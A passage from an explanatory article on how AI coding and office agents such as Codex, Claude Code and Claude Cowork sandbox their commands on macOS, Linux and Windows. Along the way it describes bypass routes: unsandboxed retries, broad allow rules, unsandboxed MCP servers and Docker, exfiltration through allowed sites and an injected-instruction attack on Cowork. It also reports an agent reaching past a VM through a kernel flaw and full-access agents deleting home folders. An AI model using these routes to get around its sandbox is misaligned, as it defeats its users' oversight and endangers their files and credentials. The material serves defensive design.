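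Codex generates a profile from the current settings and passes it to `sandbox-exec`, followed by the command. If Ana uses a Mac, a simplified profile might look like this:

```
(version 1)
(deny default)
(allow process-exec)
(allow process-fork)
(allow file-read*)
(allow file-write*
  (require-all
    (subpath "/Users/ana/club-site")
    (require-not (subpath "/Users/ana/club-site/.git"))))
(deny network*)
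```

The second line denies everything that no other rule allows. The next three let the command start programs and read files. The long rule permits writes anywhere under `club-site` except in `.git`. The last line denies network access, which the second line already does, and the fragment that Matin showed has the same redundancy. A working profile needs more rules, because ordinary programs also depend on system services.

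If Ana adds a writable root, the agent program includes it in the profile it generates for the next command, and nothing on the disk has to change. A profile can also protect a folder that doesn't exist yet. If `club-site` has no `.git` folder, the rule above stops a command from creating one.

### bubblewrap on Linux

Chromium's *The Linux Sandbox* lists seven Linux sandboxing mechanisms and explains that the browser generally uses several at once, both to confine a process and to expose less of the kernel to it. Codex and Claude Code also combine mechanisms, and both now use *bubblewrap* to restrict file access.

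bubblewrap is a small program that gives a command its own view of the disk. On Linux, *mounting* a folder means attaching it at some point in the folder tree, with settings such as "read-only". bubblewrap makes a set of mounts that only one command and its children can see. OpenAI's *codex-linux-sandbox*, a technical note from April 2026, gives the arrangement that Codex uses. For Ana it would be roughly this:

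```
bwrap --ro-bind / / \
      --bind /tmp /tmp \
      --bind /home/ana/club-site /home/ana/club-site \
      --ro-bind /home/ana/club-site/.git /home/ana/club-site/.git \
      --unshare-user --unshare-pid --unshare-net \
      --proc /proc \
      npm run clean
```

Each path appears twice because the first is the folder to attach and the second is where the command will find it. The first line mounts the whole disk read-only. The next two put writable mounts of `/tmp` and `club-site` on top of it, and the fourth makes `.git` read-only again. Because bubblewrap doesn't copy any files, the command's changes to `club-site` take effect on Ana's disk immediately. The `--unshare` options separate the command from the computer's other processes and from the network.

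Codex applies overlapping rules from the broadest folder to the narrowest, so a user can make a project writable, block writes to one folder inside it, and allow writes again in a single subfolder of that blocked folder.

Protecting a missing folder is more awkward with bubblewrap than with Seatbelt, because bubblewrap has to mount something at that location, according to OpenAI's notes on a Codex change. Codex mounts an empty device there. Claude Code puts an empty read-only file in a missing file's place and deletes it when the command ends. If something kills the session first, the empty file stays behind, and Anthropic warns that Claude Code may then be unable to save the user's permission choices.

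bubblewrap also depends on a kernel feature, unprivileged user namespaces, that some systems restrict. Ubuntu 24.04 blocks it by default, so users there have to install a security profile that makes an exception for bubblewrap. Codex uses the copy of bubblewrap installed on the computer if it can find one, but it ignores any copy in the current working folder. Presumably this prevents a downloaded project from supplying a fake one.

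### Landlock and seccomp

*Landlock* is a part of the Linux kernel that lets an ordinary process restrict itself, without administrator rights. The process first names the kinds of access it wants to control, then grants them for particular folders, and then applies the rules to itself. In shorthand:

```
control   write, create, delete
grant     write, create, delete   under /home/ana/club-site
grant     write, create, delete   under /tmp
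apply to this process, then start "npm run clean"
```

The kernel refuses any controlled access that no rule grants. A running process can add more rules, but these can only narrow its access, and its child processes inherit all its rules. OpenAI explained in May 2025 that early versions of Codex applied the rules to a single thread (a separate line of execution inside the program) and started the command from that thread. The rest of Codex remained unrestricted.

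When Landlock grants access to a folder, the grant covers everything inside it, and no rule can exclude `.git`. The agent program could instead grant access to every other item in `club-site` separately, but then the command couldn't create new files at the top level of the project. *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (Willison, 2025) reports that Codex still used Landlock for files on Linux in November 2025. This limitation is probably one reason Codex moved to bubblewrap in version 0.115. OpenAI kept Landlock as a fallback, but only for policies simple enough for Landlock to express.

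*seccomp* filters a program's system calls. The filter sees the number of the call and its arguments, which are also numbers. When a program opens a file, the argument for the file's name is only an address in memory, and the filter can't look up what is stored there. So seccomp can't distinguish `club-site/settings.yaml` from Ana's login keys. It works much better for network access, because a program has to give the type of connection as a number. A simplified filter might be:

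```
open a file                    allow  (the filter can't see which one)
create an internet connection  refuse
use io_uring                   refuse
any other call                 allow
```

(io_uring is a queue through which a program can hand operations to the kernel without making a separate system call for each. A filter on system calls wouldn't see those operations, so it has to restrict the queue itself.)

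Codex also sets a kernel flag that stops a command from gaining extra privileges by starting a program such as `sudo`. In Claude Code, the seccomp filter is optional and blocks certain connections between processes on the same computer.

By October 2026, Codex's developers were renaming parts of the Linux sandbox because the old names still referred to Landlock. According to their notes, collected in Navigara's *Michael Bolin* (2026), the sandbox now uses bubblewrap to restrict file access and seccomp to restrict system calls.

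### One command that writes in two places

Suppose the "clean" script in Ana's project runs a small program, `tidy.js`. It writes a list of files into the project and then changes the settings of her code editor. On Linux, with Codex's default sandbox, the result would be:

```
npm run clean
  shell
    node tidy.js
      1. write /home/ana/club-site/file-list.txt        succeeds
      2. write /home/ana/.config/editor/settings.json   "Read-only file system"
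```

Codex starts bubblewrap, which sets up the mounts and then runs the command. npm, the shell and `tidy.js` all inherit those mounts. When `tidy.js` opens `file-list.txt` for writing, the kernel follows the path to the writable mount of `club-site`, checks that Ana's account may write there, and allows the write. The editor's settings file is on the read-only mount of the whole disk, so the kernel returns an error when `tidy.js` tries to open it for writing, even though Ana owns the file.

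On a Mac the outcome would be the same, but Seatbelt would check each path against the profile and the error would read "Operation not permitted".

OpenAI's developers added an automated test of these two cases in October 2026. It starts a real process and confirms that a write inside the workspace succeeds and that an attempt to overwrite an existing file outside it fails and leaves the file unchanged.

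The sandbox doesn't undo the first write when the second one fails, so a command that stops halfway can leave a project half-changed. The kernel also doesn't report why it blocked a write, so the model has to infer from the error message `tidy.js` prints whether the sandbox blocked the write or the script has a bug.

### What Codex and Claude Code restrict by default

OpenAI's *Sandbox* defines three sandbox modes for Codex. In `read-only` mode, Codex can inspect files but needs approval to edit them or run commands. In `workspace-write`, the usual default, it can edit files and run routine commands inside the workspace. `danger-full-access` removes the sandbox. Claude Code's sandbox instead has only an on/off setting and lists of folders and sites that the user can adjust.

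The table compares the two products' defaults, using Anthropic's documentation as of Claude Code version 2.1.285 and OpenAI's from 2026.

| | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | On | Off until the user turns it on |
| Where commands can write | The workspace and the system's temporary folders, including `/tmp` | The working folder, any folders the user has added, and a temporary folder for that user |
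| What commands can read | Almost everything the user can | Everything except denied folders |
| Network | Off | Approved sites only |
| Built-in file tools | Same workspace limit as commands | The agent program's permission rules |
| If the sandbox can't work | Refuses the command | Runs commands without it |

(The Claude Code entries after the first describe the sandbox once the user has turned it on.)

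If Claude Code can't start its sandbox, for example because bubblewrap is missing, it runs commands with the user's full access by default (last row). The `failIfUnavailable` setting makes it exit instead. Codex's default is safer, because a person who has turned on a sandbox probably expects commands to run inside it.

Both products let commands write temporary files, which many programs need to do. On Linux, Codex lets commands write to the shared `/tmp`, so a command could damage temporary files that belong to Ana's other programs. Claude Code avoids most of this risk by giving sandboxed commands their own temporary folder. Commands inside and outside the sandbox then look for temporary files in different places, so Anthropic advises passing files between them through the working folder.

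These limits would have prevented many of the full-access deletions that OpenAI explained in July 2026. In `workspace-write` mode, a command to delete Ana's home folder would have deleted almost nothing outside `club-site`. But if she had started Codex in her home folder, that folder would have been the workspace.

A wide writable root has a similar effect. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) described how it configures Codex for its own staff, who can't choose full access. The sample settings still make all of `~/development` writable, which is convenient for someone who works across several projects but means that a mistake in one project can affect all the others.

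OpenAI is also replacing its modes with *permission profiles*, which combine file and network rules under one name. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes them as a beta feature, and they can't be combined with the older settings. If any configuration file that Codex loads still contains `sandbox_mode`, Codex normally uses the old settings and ignores the new default profile, so anyone who writes a strict profile should check the other files for old settings.

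When the user turns on Claude Code's sandbox, its *auto-allow* mode runs most sandboxed commands without asking. Anthropic reports that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in its own use. The results can look inconsistent because, in the mode where Claude Code normally asks about each change, it would ask Ana before using its built-in tool to edit `settings.yaml`, but not before running a sandboxed command that makes the same edit. Her deny rules still block matching commands, and her specific ask rules still cause a prompt.

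Anthropic suggests testing the sandbox by asking Claude to create an empty file in the home folder, and declining if Claude offers to retry outside the sandbox. Typing a file-creation command into Claude Code's own shell prompt isn't a reliable test, because commands typed there usually run outside the sandbox. Codex has a `codex sandbox` command to test its policy directly.

### What stays outside the sandbox

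The largest gap is that the sandbox doesn't cover software the agent program starts for itself. In Claude Code, this includes local MCP servers and *hooks* (commands that run automatically at set points in a session). In Codex, MCP servers are also outside the sandbox and have separate controls. So if Ana connects a local server that can edit files, the mounts or profile that restrict her shell commands don't restrict the server.

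OpenAI began to address this in October 2026. Codex can now send a local MCP server the current sandbox policy and the location of a verified copy of Codex that can start commands under that policy. As with the protocol's old roots, a server can ignore this information, so it helps only when the server's developers choose to use it.

A stricter approach is to sandbox the whole agent program, which also puts its built-in file tools under the operating system's limits. Anthropic publishes its sandbox as a separate package that can wrap Claude Code itself or a single MCP server. A sandbox around the whole program must allow the access the program needs for its own work, such as contacting the model and saving its settings, and everything inside the sandbox shares that access.

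Inheritance is limited too, because it covers the processes that a command starts but not programs that were already running and accept requests. A sandboxed command can't write to Ana's photos, but a background service with more access might do so on its behalf, which is Hardy's confused deputy again. Anthropic gives the example of Docker, which runs software in containers. A command that can contact Docker's background service effectively has access to the whole computer.

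The defence is to block these connections unless the user needs one. On macOS, Claude Code blocks Apple Events, the messages that programs use to control each other, and Anthropic warns that allowing them lets a sandboxed command launch other applications without restrictions. On Linux, Claude Code needs the optional seccomp filter to block connections to local services, so someone who installs only the required packages gets the file limits but not this protection.

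### When a blocked command asks to run again outside

Some legitimate commands fail in a sandbox. npm may need to write to a shared cache in Ana's home folder, and Docker doesn't work inside Claude Code's sandbox. Both products therefore let the agent request to run such a command without the sandbox.

Codex's default approval policy is `on-request`, in which the model requests approval when it determines that it needs more access. An OpenAI training presentation, *Codex 301 Advanced Features and Automations*, also lists `on-failure`, in which Codex offers to run a command outside the sandbox after it has failed inside. In Claude Code, when a sandboxed command fails, Claude examines the error and may retry the command with the `dangerouslyDisableSandbox` parameter. In the ordinary modes, the user then sees a prompt titled "Bash command (unsandboxed)". In auto mode, a second model decides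 whether to allow the command.

The retry lifts every limit, even if the command needed only one more file. If Ana approves it so that `tidy.js` can change her editor's settings, npm and every program it starts can also write to her photos and login keys. Windows Vista's prompts had the same weakness. The command also starts again from the beginning, so it may repeat steps that already succeeded.

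The retry doesn't always cause a prompt, either. In Claude Code, an allow rule that matches a command also approves running it outside the sandbox. Ana might add `npm run *` to her allow list to avoid interruptions, without realising that the rule also lets those commands run outside the sandbox. She can add an ask rule for the parameter itself, which takes precedence over the allow rule.

Opening one more folder is usually a better repair. Ana could give sandboxed commands write access to the npm cache and leave the rest of her home folder read-only. In Claude Code's settings, together with the two settings that close the fallbacks, that would be:

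```
{
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "failIfUnavailable": true,
    "allowUnsandboxedCommands": false,
    "filesystem": { "allowWrite": ["~/.npm"] }
  }
}
```

If `allowUnsandboxedCommands` is false, Claude Code ignores the parameter that requests a retry. Ana would have to run any incompatible command herself or add it to the list of excluded commands, which run outside the sandbox under the ordinary permission rules. Anthropic advises keeping the patterns on that list narrow. If a pattern covers a script in the working folder, Claude can edit the script and run it with full access. A project's own settings can also add to the list, unless an administrator or a start-up option enforces the strict setting.

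OpenAI's configuration for its own staff also lets common harmless commands, such as one that views a proposed code change on GitHub, run outside the sandbox without approval. That seems reasonable for a command with one well-understood purpose, but much less so for npm or Python.

### Why file limits need network limits

Both companies' sandboxes restrict network access as well as writes, mainly because the default policies restrict writing much more than reading. A command that can't change Ana's login keys can still read them, and if it has an open network connection, it can send them to someone else. Users can deny access to particular files, but Claude Code has no built-in list of credentials to protect.

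The network limit also depends on the write limit. If a command can write anywhere, it can alter a file that an unrestricted program will later run, and that program can use the network. Anthropic therefore argues that a sandbox needs both limits, since a gap in either can let a command get around the other. Matin adds that many hidden instructions arrive over the network, for instance in a comment on a public bug report. Without a connection, a command can't fetch such text or act on it by sending files away.

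Codex blocks network access for commands by default, and OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* states that a command that needs the network requires approval. Installing packages is a routine part of programming and usually needs a connection, so it usually requires approval too.

Claude Code uses a *proxy*, a program outside the sandbox that passes on connections. On Linux, bubblewrap gives the command a separate network whose only route to the outside is through the proxy. On macOS, Seatbelt by default blocks connections to anything except the proxy. The proxy checks each site's name against a list of allowed sites, which starts empty. When a command needs a new site, Ana can allow it for the session or permanently. The command stays in the sandbox either way, so she grants it much less than she would by letting it retry with no limits.

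Filtering by site name is still fairly coarse. The proxy doesn't normally inspect encrypted traffic, so it can't tell a download from an upload. If Ana allows `github.com` so that a command can fetch code, commands may also be able to send her files to somebody else's project there.

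## 2025 to 2026: Windows folders, accounts and the registry

On macOS and Linux, an agent program can write a policy and have the operating system run a command under it. Windows had no ready-made equivalent that suited an agent. In September 2025, Codex still had no sandbox on Windows, so Windows users had to either approve nearly every command, even those that only read files, or give Codex full access. OpenAI eventually built a sandbox from the accounts and permissions that Windows uses to keep people's files separate.

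### Three mechanisms that OpenAI rejected

*AppContainer* is a Windows sandbox for applications. A program inside one starts with almost no access. Windows gives the container an identity, and the developer adds that identity to the ACL of each resource the program needs, as Microsoft's *Implementing an AppContainer* explains. The protection is strong, and Microsoft's *Public preview improve Win32 app security via app isolation* (2023) describes AppContainer as a recognised security boundary. But it suits programs whose needs the developer knows in advance. Codex runs shells, Git, Python, package managers and any other program the model calls, so Wiesen judged AppContainer "the wrong shape for the problem".

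*Windows Sandbox* is a virtual machine that opens a fresh Windows desktop and deletes everything inside it when the session ends. It can run almost any software and isolates it well from the real system. But Codex has to work on the user's actual project with the tools already installed on the computer, so OpenAI would have had to set up each new desktop and connect it to the real files. Windows Home also doesn't include Windows Sandbox, which ruled it out for many users.

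*Integrity levels*, such as low, medium and high, rate how far Windows trusts a process or file. A process can't write to anything with a higher level than its own, even if the ACL would allow it. Ordinary personal files have a medium level, so OpenAI could have run commands at low integrity and relabelled the workspace as low, and Windows would have blocked writes nearly everywhere else. This wouldn't have required administrator rights. But OpenAI wanted to open the workspace only to its own sandbox, and the low label would also have let other low-integrity processes, the ones Windows trusts least, write there.

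### Two checks on every write

Windows ACLs identify users, groups and login sessions by *security identifiers* (SIDs). Software can also create a synthetic SID that doesn't belong to any real user. Codex creates one named `sandbox-write` and adds it to the ACLs of certain folders. If Ana's laptop runs Windows and `club-site` is in her user folder, the permissions that matter would be roughly these:

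```
C:\Users\Ana\club-site         Ana: full control
                               sandbox-write: write, execute, delete
C:\Users\Ana\club-site\.git    Ana: full control
                               sandbox-write: writing denied
C:\Users\Ana\Documents         Ana: full control
```

Codex gives `sandbox-write` write access to any writable roots in the same way. Besides `.git`, it denies writes to `.codex` and `.agents`, two folders in the project that can hold settings and instructions for agents.

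These entries wouldn't limit a command that ran with Ana's ordinary token, because her account has full control of all three folders. So Codex starts each command with a *write-restricted token*, which carries an additional list of SIDs. In Codex the list contains Everyone (the Windows group that includes all users), the current login session and `sandbox-write`. Whenever the process tries to write, Windows makes two checks:

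```
account check    may the process's account write here?
sandbox check    may at least one SID on the list write here?

the write succeeds only if both answers are yes
```

For three of Ana's files, the results are:

| File | Account check | Sandbox check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `club-site\settings.yaml` | Yes, Ana may write | Yes, `sandbox-write` may write | Write succeeds |
| `club-site\.git\config` | Yes, Ana may write | No, the ACL denies `sandbox-write` | Write fails |
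| `Documents\minutes.docx` | Yes, Ana may write | No, the ACL has no entry for any SID on the list | Write fails |

The additional check applies only to writes, so a command can still read whatever Ana can. It also applies only to processes with the restricted token, so Ana's text editor, which has an ordinary token, can still change files in `.git`. Because both checks must succeed, an entry for `sandbox-write` can't let a command change a file that Ana isn't allowed to change.

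Because the list includes Everyone, a command passes both checks on any folder whose ACL lets Everyone write, even if the folder has nothing to do with the workspace. Codex presumably includes Everyone and the login session because ordinary programs use some system objects that are open only to those SIDs. OpenAI's *Windows*, the guide for Codex users, says that Codex may warn about folders that Everyone can write to, and recommends removing that access where appropriate. The sandbox can't fully protect these folders otherwise.

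ACLs also make the policy slower to change than on a Mac, where Codex generates a new profile. On Windows it has to change permissions on the disk, which can take a long time in a large workspace. The new ACL entries stay on Ana's real folders, but they affect only processes that carry the synthetic SID.

### Why Codex now runs commands under a separate account

OpenAI's first working version ran commands under the user's own account with this restricted token. It limited file writes well and needed no administrator rights, but it could barely limit network access. Codex set environment variables that directed network traffic to a dead address, and put dummy versions of some network programs where Windows would find them before the real ones. This stopped many ordinary tools from connecting, but a program that ignored the variables could still open a connection directly.

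Windows Firewall could block the connections properly, but OpenAI couldn't write a rule that matched only the sandboxed commands, because the firewall can't match on a SID in a token's restricted list. A rule for `codex.exe` wouldn't cover the Python process that Codex starts, while a rule for `python.exe` would block all of Ana's other Python programs. A rule for her account would also block her browser.

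OpenAI therefore gave the commands accounts of their own. Codex creates two local users, `CodexSandboxOffline` and `CodexSandboxOnline`, and a firewall rule blocks outgoing traffic from the offline one. Each command still has a write-restricted token with the same kind of list:

```
codex.exe                        runs as Ana
  codex-command-runner.exe       runs as CodexSandboxOffline
    npm run clean                same account, write-restricted token
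```

Codex uses an intermediate program, the runner, because `codex.exe`, running as Ana, couldn't reliably start a process with another user's restricted token on Windows. The runner starts under the sandbox account, restricts its own token and then launches the command.

OpenAI made this change for the network, but it also strengthens the file limit. In the earlier design, a command that tried to overwrite `minutes.docx` passed the account check and failed only the sandbox check. Now it should fail both, because setup gives the sandbox account permission to read Ana's user folder but not to write throughout it. The separate account doesn't protect folders that Everyone can change, because Everyone includes the sandbox accounts.

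Creating accounts and firewall rules requires administrator rights, so Windows shows a User Account Control prompt during setup. OpenAI put this work in a separate program so that Codex can run with ordinary rights. Setup also encrypts the new accounts' passwords and stores them where the sandbox users can't read them.

The new accounts couldn't read most of what Ana can, because Windows doesn't normally let one user read another's personal folder. Setup now adds read permissions to her user folder, the Windows folder and the folders for installed programs. It does this in the background because it can be slow, and the list of folders may be incomplete. If a command fails because it can't read some other folder, Ana can allow that folder for the session with `/sandbox-add-read-dir`.

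On a company laptop, the employer's policy might forbid the new local accounts or firewall changes this setup needs, or let Codex create the accounts but stop them from running commands. Codex then falls back to an "unelevated" sandbox, a version of the earlier design that OpenAI describes as weaker but still useful. The two checks still restrict file writes, so the fallback mainly weakens network protection. Ana could instead run Codex inside WSL2, Microsoft's Linux environment for Windows, where Codex uses the Linux sandbox.

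### The registry

Wiesen describes limits on files and the network but doesn't mention the registry. Registry keys also have ACLs, so Windows checks a process's token against them much as it does for files.

Two of the registry's main branches matter here. `HKEY_LOCAL_MACHINE` holds settings for the whole computer, such as which background services start with Windows. Ordinary programs can read most of it, but they generally need administrator rights to change it. `HKEY_CURRENT_USER` holds the settings of one account, such as Ana's desktop background and her preferences in many programs. Her programs can change these settings without a prompt.

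Each branch has a key named `Run` that lists programs to start at sign-in. An entry in the machine-wide list affects everyone who uses the computer, so adding one requires administrator rights. Ana can add to her own list without those rights, because its programs start only when she signs in and get only her ordinary rights. Chat and file-syncing programs use this list to start automatically.

That arrangement is sensible for software Ana installs but risky with an agent. As with a shell start-up file, an unrestricted command could add an entry that takes effect later, outside any sandbox, and Ana would see no User Account Control prompt.

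Codex's restricted token should block that entry, even though OpenAI designed it mainly for files. The ACLs on Ana's personal keys normally give write access to her, administrators and Windows itself, but not to Everyone or her login session. Codex's setup adds `sandbox-write` only to folders. So a command running under her account with the restricted token would pass the account check but fail the sandbox check.

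A separate account adds another barrier, because `HKEY_CURRENT_USER` refers to the settings of whichever account is running the program. For a command running as `CodexSandboxOffline`, it refers to that account's settings, not Ana's. Her settings are still in the registry under her own SID, but Windows denies other ordinary accounts access to them by default. Holmwood (2026) makes the same point in *MXC Internals* about a newer Microsoft sandbox that also creates a separate account.

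With default permissions, then, the results for registry writes should be:

| Write to | Ordinary program run by Ana | Command with a restricted token, as Ana | Command with a restricted token, as a sandbox account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-wide settings | Mostly fails without administrator rights | Fails | Fails |
| Ana's own settings, including her `Run` list | Succeeds | Fails the sandbox check | Fails both checks |

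Unusual permissions on a particular key could change any of these results, as they can for folders.

Codex has no registry equivalent of a writable root, so it can't allow writes to only selected parts of the registry. A program that has to save a preference there may fail in the sandbox, and so may a reasonable request. If Ana asks the agent to change a Windows setting, the agent will probably need to run the command outside the sandbox, with no file or network limits.

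Windows also has *registry virtualization*, the registry counterpart of Windows Vista's redirection of file writes. It isn't a sandbox, despite its name. When an old 32-bit program without administrator rights tries to save a machine-wide software setting, Windows can put the value in a private area of the user's own settings, so nothing changes for other accounts.

Virtualization gives almost no protection against an agent. It doesn't apply to 64-bit programs or to programs that declare which rights they need, which together include most current developer tools. It also doesn't affect writes to `HKEY_CURRENT_USER`, where an ordinary process can change Ana's `Run` list. It can even mislead an agent, because an old program may report success after a write that never reached the machine-wide setting. The agent should read the setting back with a different program before telling Ana that it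 has changed.

### Microsoft's agent workspace

Meanwhile, Microsoft was preparing Windows for agents that use ordinary applications by clicking and typing. On 16 October 2025, Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* announced a preview of Copilot Actions, an agent that can organise files or update documents on the user's computer. It runs in an *agent workspace*, which is a separate Windows session with its own desktop rather than a folder. The agent can work there while the user does something else.

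Each agent gets a standard account, without administrator rights, so Windows can use ACLs to limit the agent's access much as it does for another person who shares the computer. Logs can also show whether Ana or the agent deleted a file, which isn't possible from the account name alone when an agent runs under her account. The feature is off by default. Only an administrator can turn it on, and doing so turns it on for everyone who uses the computer.

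An agent with its own account would normally have little access to Ana's personal files, so Windows lets agents request access to six folders in her profile: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. According to Windows Latest, Microsoft's early documentation implied that turning on the feature gave agents access to these folders automatically. After the site asked about it, Microsoft updated its support article on 5 December 2025 to describe a consent step in newer preview versions.

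That article, Microsoft (2025), lists three choices for each agent: always allow access, ask every time, or never allow it. Ana can choose differently for each agent, but each choice covers all six folders. To let Copilot rename holiday photos in Pictures, she also has to let it read and change her documents.

The same article lists the principle that an agent's privileges should be "granular, specific and time bound". Consent to all six folders isn't very granular, and "always allow" has no time limit. The prompt also covers only access to the folders, not the particular changes the agent will make there. Copilot Actions may ask for further approval before a sensitive step, and Ana can watch its progress and take over. But once she allows access, the ACLs will let the agent overwrite any file in the six folders that the grant covers.

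If a user denies consent, the agent can still use any folder that all signed-in users can reach, such as the public user profile, and by default it can also use applications installed for all users. Anyone who keeps private files in a shared folder should check its permissions before turning the feature on.

Local MCP servers run outside the command sandbox in Codex and Claude Code, a gap that Microsoft's design closes. Microsoft's *agent connectors* are MCP servers registered with Windows, and in newer preview versions Windows runs them inside the agent workspace by default. Windows also asks permission before an agent uses them.

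### A policy for each program

The agent workspace didn't give programmers a way to confine one command to one project, which OpenAI had needed. Microsoft offered something closer to this in June 2026 with an early preview of Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), a toolkit for agent developers. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) describes two main arrangements. *Process isolation* restricts a command within the user's own session and is meant for coding agents, which need to respond quickly. *Session isolation* runs longer tasks under a separate account and away from the user's desktop and clipboard.

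MXC became generally available on 7 October. Microsoft's announcement, reproduced in Windows 11 Forum's *Microsoft Execution Containers*, gives the example of an agent updating a website. The agent can change the website's files and read the production server's configuration, but it can't change that configuration. The developer or an administrator sets the policy outside the agent's control, so code the agent generates can't give itself more access.

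For Ana, the file part of an MXC policy might look like this:

```
may change    C:\Users\Ana\club-site
may read      the folders that contain Git, Node.js and npm
```

By default on Windows, MXC applies such a policy using AppContainer, which OpenAI had rejected. OpenAI's objection still partly applies, because somebody has to list what the command will need. Microsoft's toolkit has a function that finds the user's development tools and makes their folders readable. This should work for common tools, but a build that reads an unlisted folder may fail. Codex avoids most such failures by letting commands read almost everything, including files that Ana would prefer to keep private. MXC's lists therefore protect credentials better, but probably cause more commands to fail.

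Holmwood found in the preview's source code that MXC chooses between several ways of applying the file rules. If Windows has a suitable built-in function, MXC passes it the whole policy and Windows creates the container. Otherwise, MXC can add the container's identity to the ACLs of the listed files and folders. It then has to remove those entries afterwards and, when it next starts, check for any left behind by a crash. Microsoft's fallback therefore involves the same kind of changes to real folders that made OpenAI's sandbox slow to adjust.

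Session isolation works more like Codex's separate accounts. Windows creates a new user for the agent, and MXC shares the requested folders with that user. MXC ignores requests to share an entire drive or the main Windows folder, because everything inside would inherit the permission. By default, the agent can't access Ana's registry settings or the rest of her profile. The policy format that Holmwood examined has lists for files but none for registry keys, so a developer couldn't use it to give a command access to one harmless key.

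Microsoft warned that some of the June preview's policies gave too much access and that nobody should treat any of them as a security boundary yet. On Windows, the preview also didn't support denied paths, so a developer couldn't make `club-site` writable and then explicitly deny access to `.git`.

Version 1.0 supports the default container only on Windows 11 24H2 or later, according to CodeReport Global's *Microsoft MXC 1.0* (2026). The virtual-machine options were still experimental at release. CodeReport Global advises developers to test the file rules on the exact version of Windows and type of container they plan to use, because support varies. It also warns against running untrusted code in MXC's audit mode, a diagnostic setting that turns off the sandbox's protection.

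MXC protects only the parts of an agent that its developer puts inside it. Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* describes one arrangement in which the agent runs in the user's own session, its tool calls run in containers, and a person can still confirm sensitive actions. A developer could instead put the whole agent program in a container.

GitHub's Copilot CLI, a command-line coding agent, had adopted process isolation by June. OpenAI was more tentative. Wiesen said working with Microsoft on MXC let OpenAI "explore new patterns" for running code safely. OpenAI's guide for Codex users offers its own two Windows sandboxes and the Linux one, but not MXC. Millward (2026), in *Microsoft’s AI-Powered Windows Strategy*, reported on 9 October that Microsoft would "soon" let companies use Intune, the service many employers use to control staff computers, to manage its process containers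 for agents that use MXC.

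## 2026: Office agents that see only the folders they are given

A command sandbox still leaves some decisions to the user, such as whether a blocked command can safely run again outside the sandbox. Anthropic thought most programmers could judge this because they work with shell commands all the time, but office workers generally can't. Anthropic gives the example of `find . -name "*.tmp" -exec rm {} \;`, which deletes every file ending in `.tmp` from a folder and all its subfolders.

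Anthropic therefore wanted Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, to have a limit that didn't depend on the user's answers. It put the agent in a virtual machine and let the user choose which folders to connect. The first preview, for Macs, came out on 12 January 2026, according to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), and the general release for macOS and Windows followed on 9 April.

### A second computer inside the first

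The real computer is the *host*, and the system inside the virtual machine is the *guest*. A *hypervisor*, the software that runs virtual machines, keeps them apart. macOS and Windows each include one, and Cowork uses the computer's built-in hypervisor to run a Linux guest with its own kernel, files and processes.

Suppose Ana also looks after the sports club's accounts. She connects the folder `club-accounts` and asks Claude to rename the receipts by date and add up the totals. In Cowork's original design, the guest would see this much of her laptop:

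| On Ana's laptop | Inside the guest |
|---|---|
| `Documents/club-accounts` | Mounted, so commands can use it |
| `.claude`, which holds Claude's own settings | Mounted |
| `Documents/minutes.docx` | Not there |
| Login keys | Not there |

The mounted folder is the real one, so a command that renames a receipt renames it on Ana's disk. A command that looks for `minutes.docx`, which is outside that folder, finds nothing. This setup is stricter than the default sandboxes in Codex and Claude Code, which stop commands from changing most of the disk but let them read nearly all of it.

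The limit also works for commands that nobody has read. If Claude made the mistake that OpenAI explained in July 2026 and deleted a home folder, the command would find only the guest's home folder. (It could still empty `club-accounts` if the guest had mounted it there.)

The folder limit depends on what the host shares with the guest. In July 2026, TechRadar's *It's not just OpenAI models escaping and running riot* reported that the security company Accomplish AI had found that on Macs the host shared more than the connected folder, and that a flaw in the guest's Linux kernel let the agent reach the rest. The defence is to share only the connected folders, so that even an agent with full control of the guest can reach nothing else, and to keep the guest's kernel up to date.

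### Three ways to share a folder

Anthropic describes three mount modes for Cowork, which differ in what the guest may do with a folder:

| Mode | What it prevents | What can still go wrong in the folder |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Any change | Claude can read every file, and may pass the contents on |
| Read-write without deletion | Removing files | Claude can overwrite files or add unwanted ones |
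| Read-write | Nothing inside the folder | Claude can overwrite or delete everything |

Unlike a command filter, the middle mode can block a deletion no matter which program attempts it. But it still lets programs overwrite a file's contents. If a faulty script saves a blank sheet over `totals.xlsx`, Ana loses her figures, so she needs a backup with either writable mode.

Cowork also asks before it permanently deletes anything, whatever approval setting the user has chosen, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely*. The no-deletion mode probably lets it apply this rule to shell commands. But in the version of Claude Desktop for companies that get the model through their own provider, a scheduled task can reuse a saved approval to delete from a folder for 30 days by default.

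Read-only access stops an agent from changing files but not from leaking them. It wouldn't have stopped the earlier attack on a Cowork user, because Claude only needed to read the files to send them to the attacker. Cowork's network filter allowed the transfer because the files went to Anthropic's own service, which Cowork needs to work. Anthropic fixed this with a proxy in the guest that rejects requests carrying any key other than the user's.

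If an attacker gets Claude to save instructions in a writable folder, those instructions can influence Claude again when it reads the folder in a later session. Neither writable mode prevents this.

Companies can decide which folders their staff may connect. If the club managed Ana's laptop, its list might be:

```
[{"path": "~/Documents/club-accounts", "mode": "rw"},
 {"path": "~/Documents/old-accounts",  "mode": "ro"}]
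```

Ana could then have Claude compare this year's figures with old ones without putting the old ones at risk. She couldn't connect other folders. Anthropic's *Desktop and filesystem access* explains that an empty list leaves the agent with only its own scratch space.

The same "Read only" setting is weaker in the part of Claude Desktop that runs Claude Code. Anthropic's *Enterprise configuration for Claude Desktop* warns that the setting restricts Claude's file tools there, but not shell commands, local MCP servers or hooks. Anthropic advises companies to use operating-system permissions for any folder that must not change, and to avoid listing a home folder, which contains login keys and start-up files.

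Docker's sandbox for coding agents, which also uses a virtual machine, offers different mount options. According to Docker, a developer can share no folder, share the real one with full write access, or use *clone mode*, in which the agent works on a private copy and the original is read-only. Clone mode addresses the blank-spreadsheet problem because a bad overwrite damages only the copy. But it works with code repositories, which have established tools for bringing changes back into the original, and most office folders lack such tools.

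### What Anthropic moved out of the machine

At first, Anthropic ran the whole agent in the guest, including the *agent loop*, the part of the program that exchanges messages with the model and carries out its tool calls. Anthropic saw this as a security advantage because Cowork had no process outside the guest that could let a command run outside the sandbox. In Claude Code, a persuasive injected instruction or a tired user's click may allow that.

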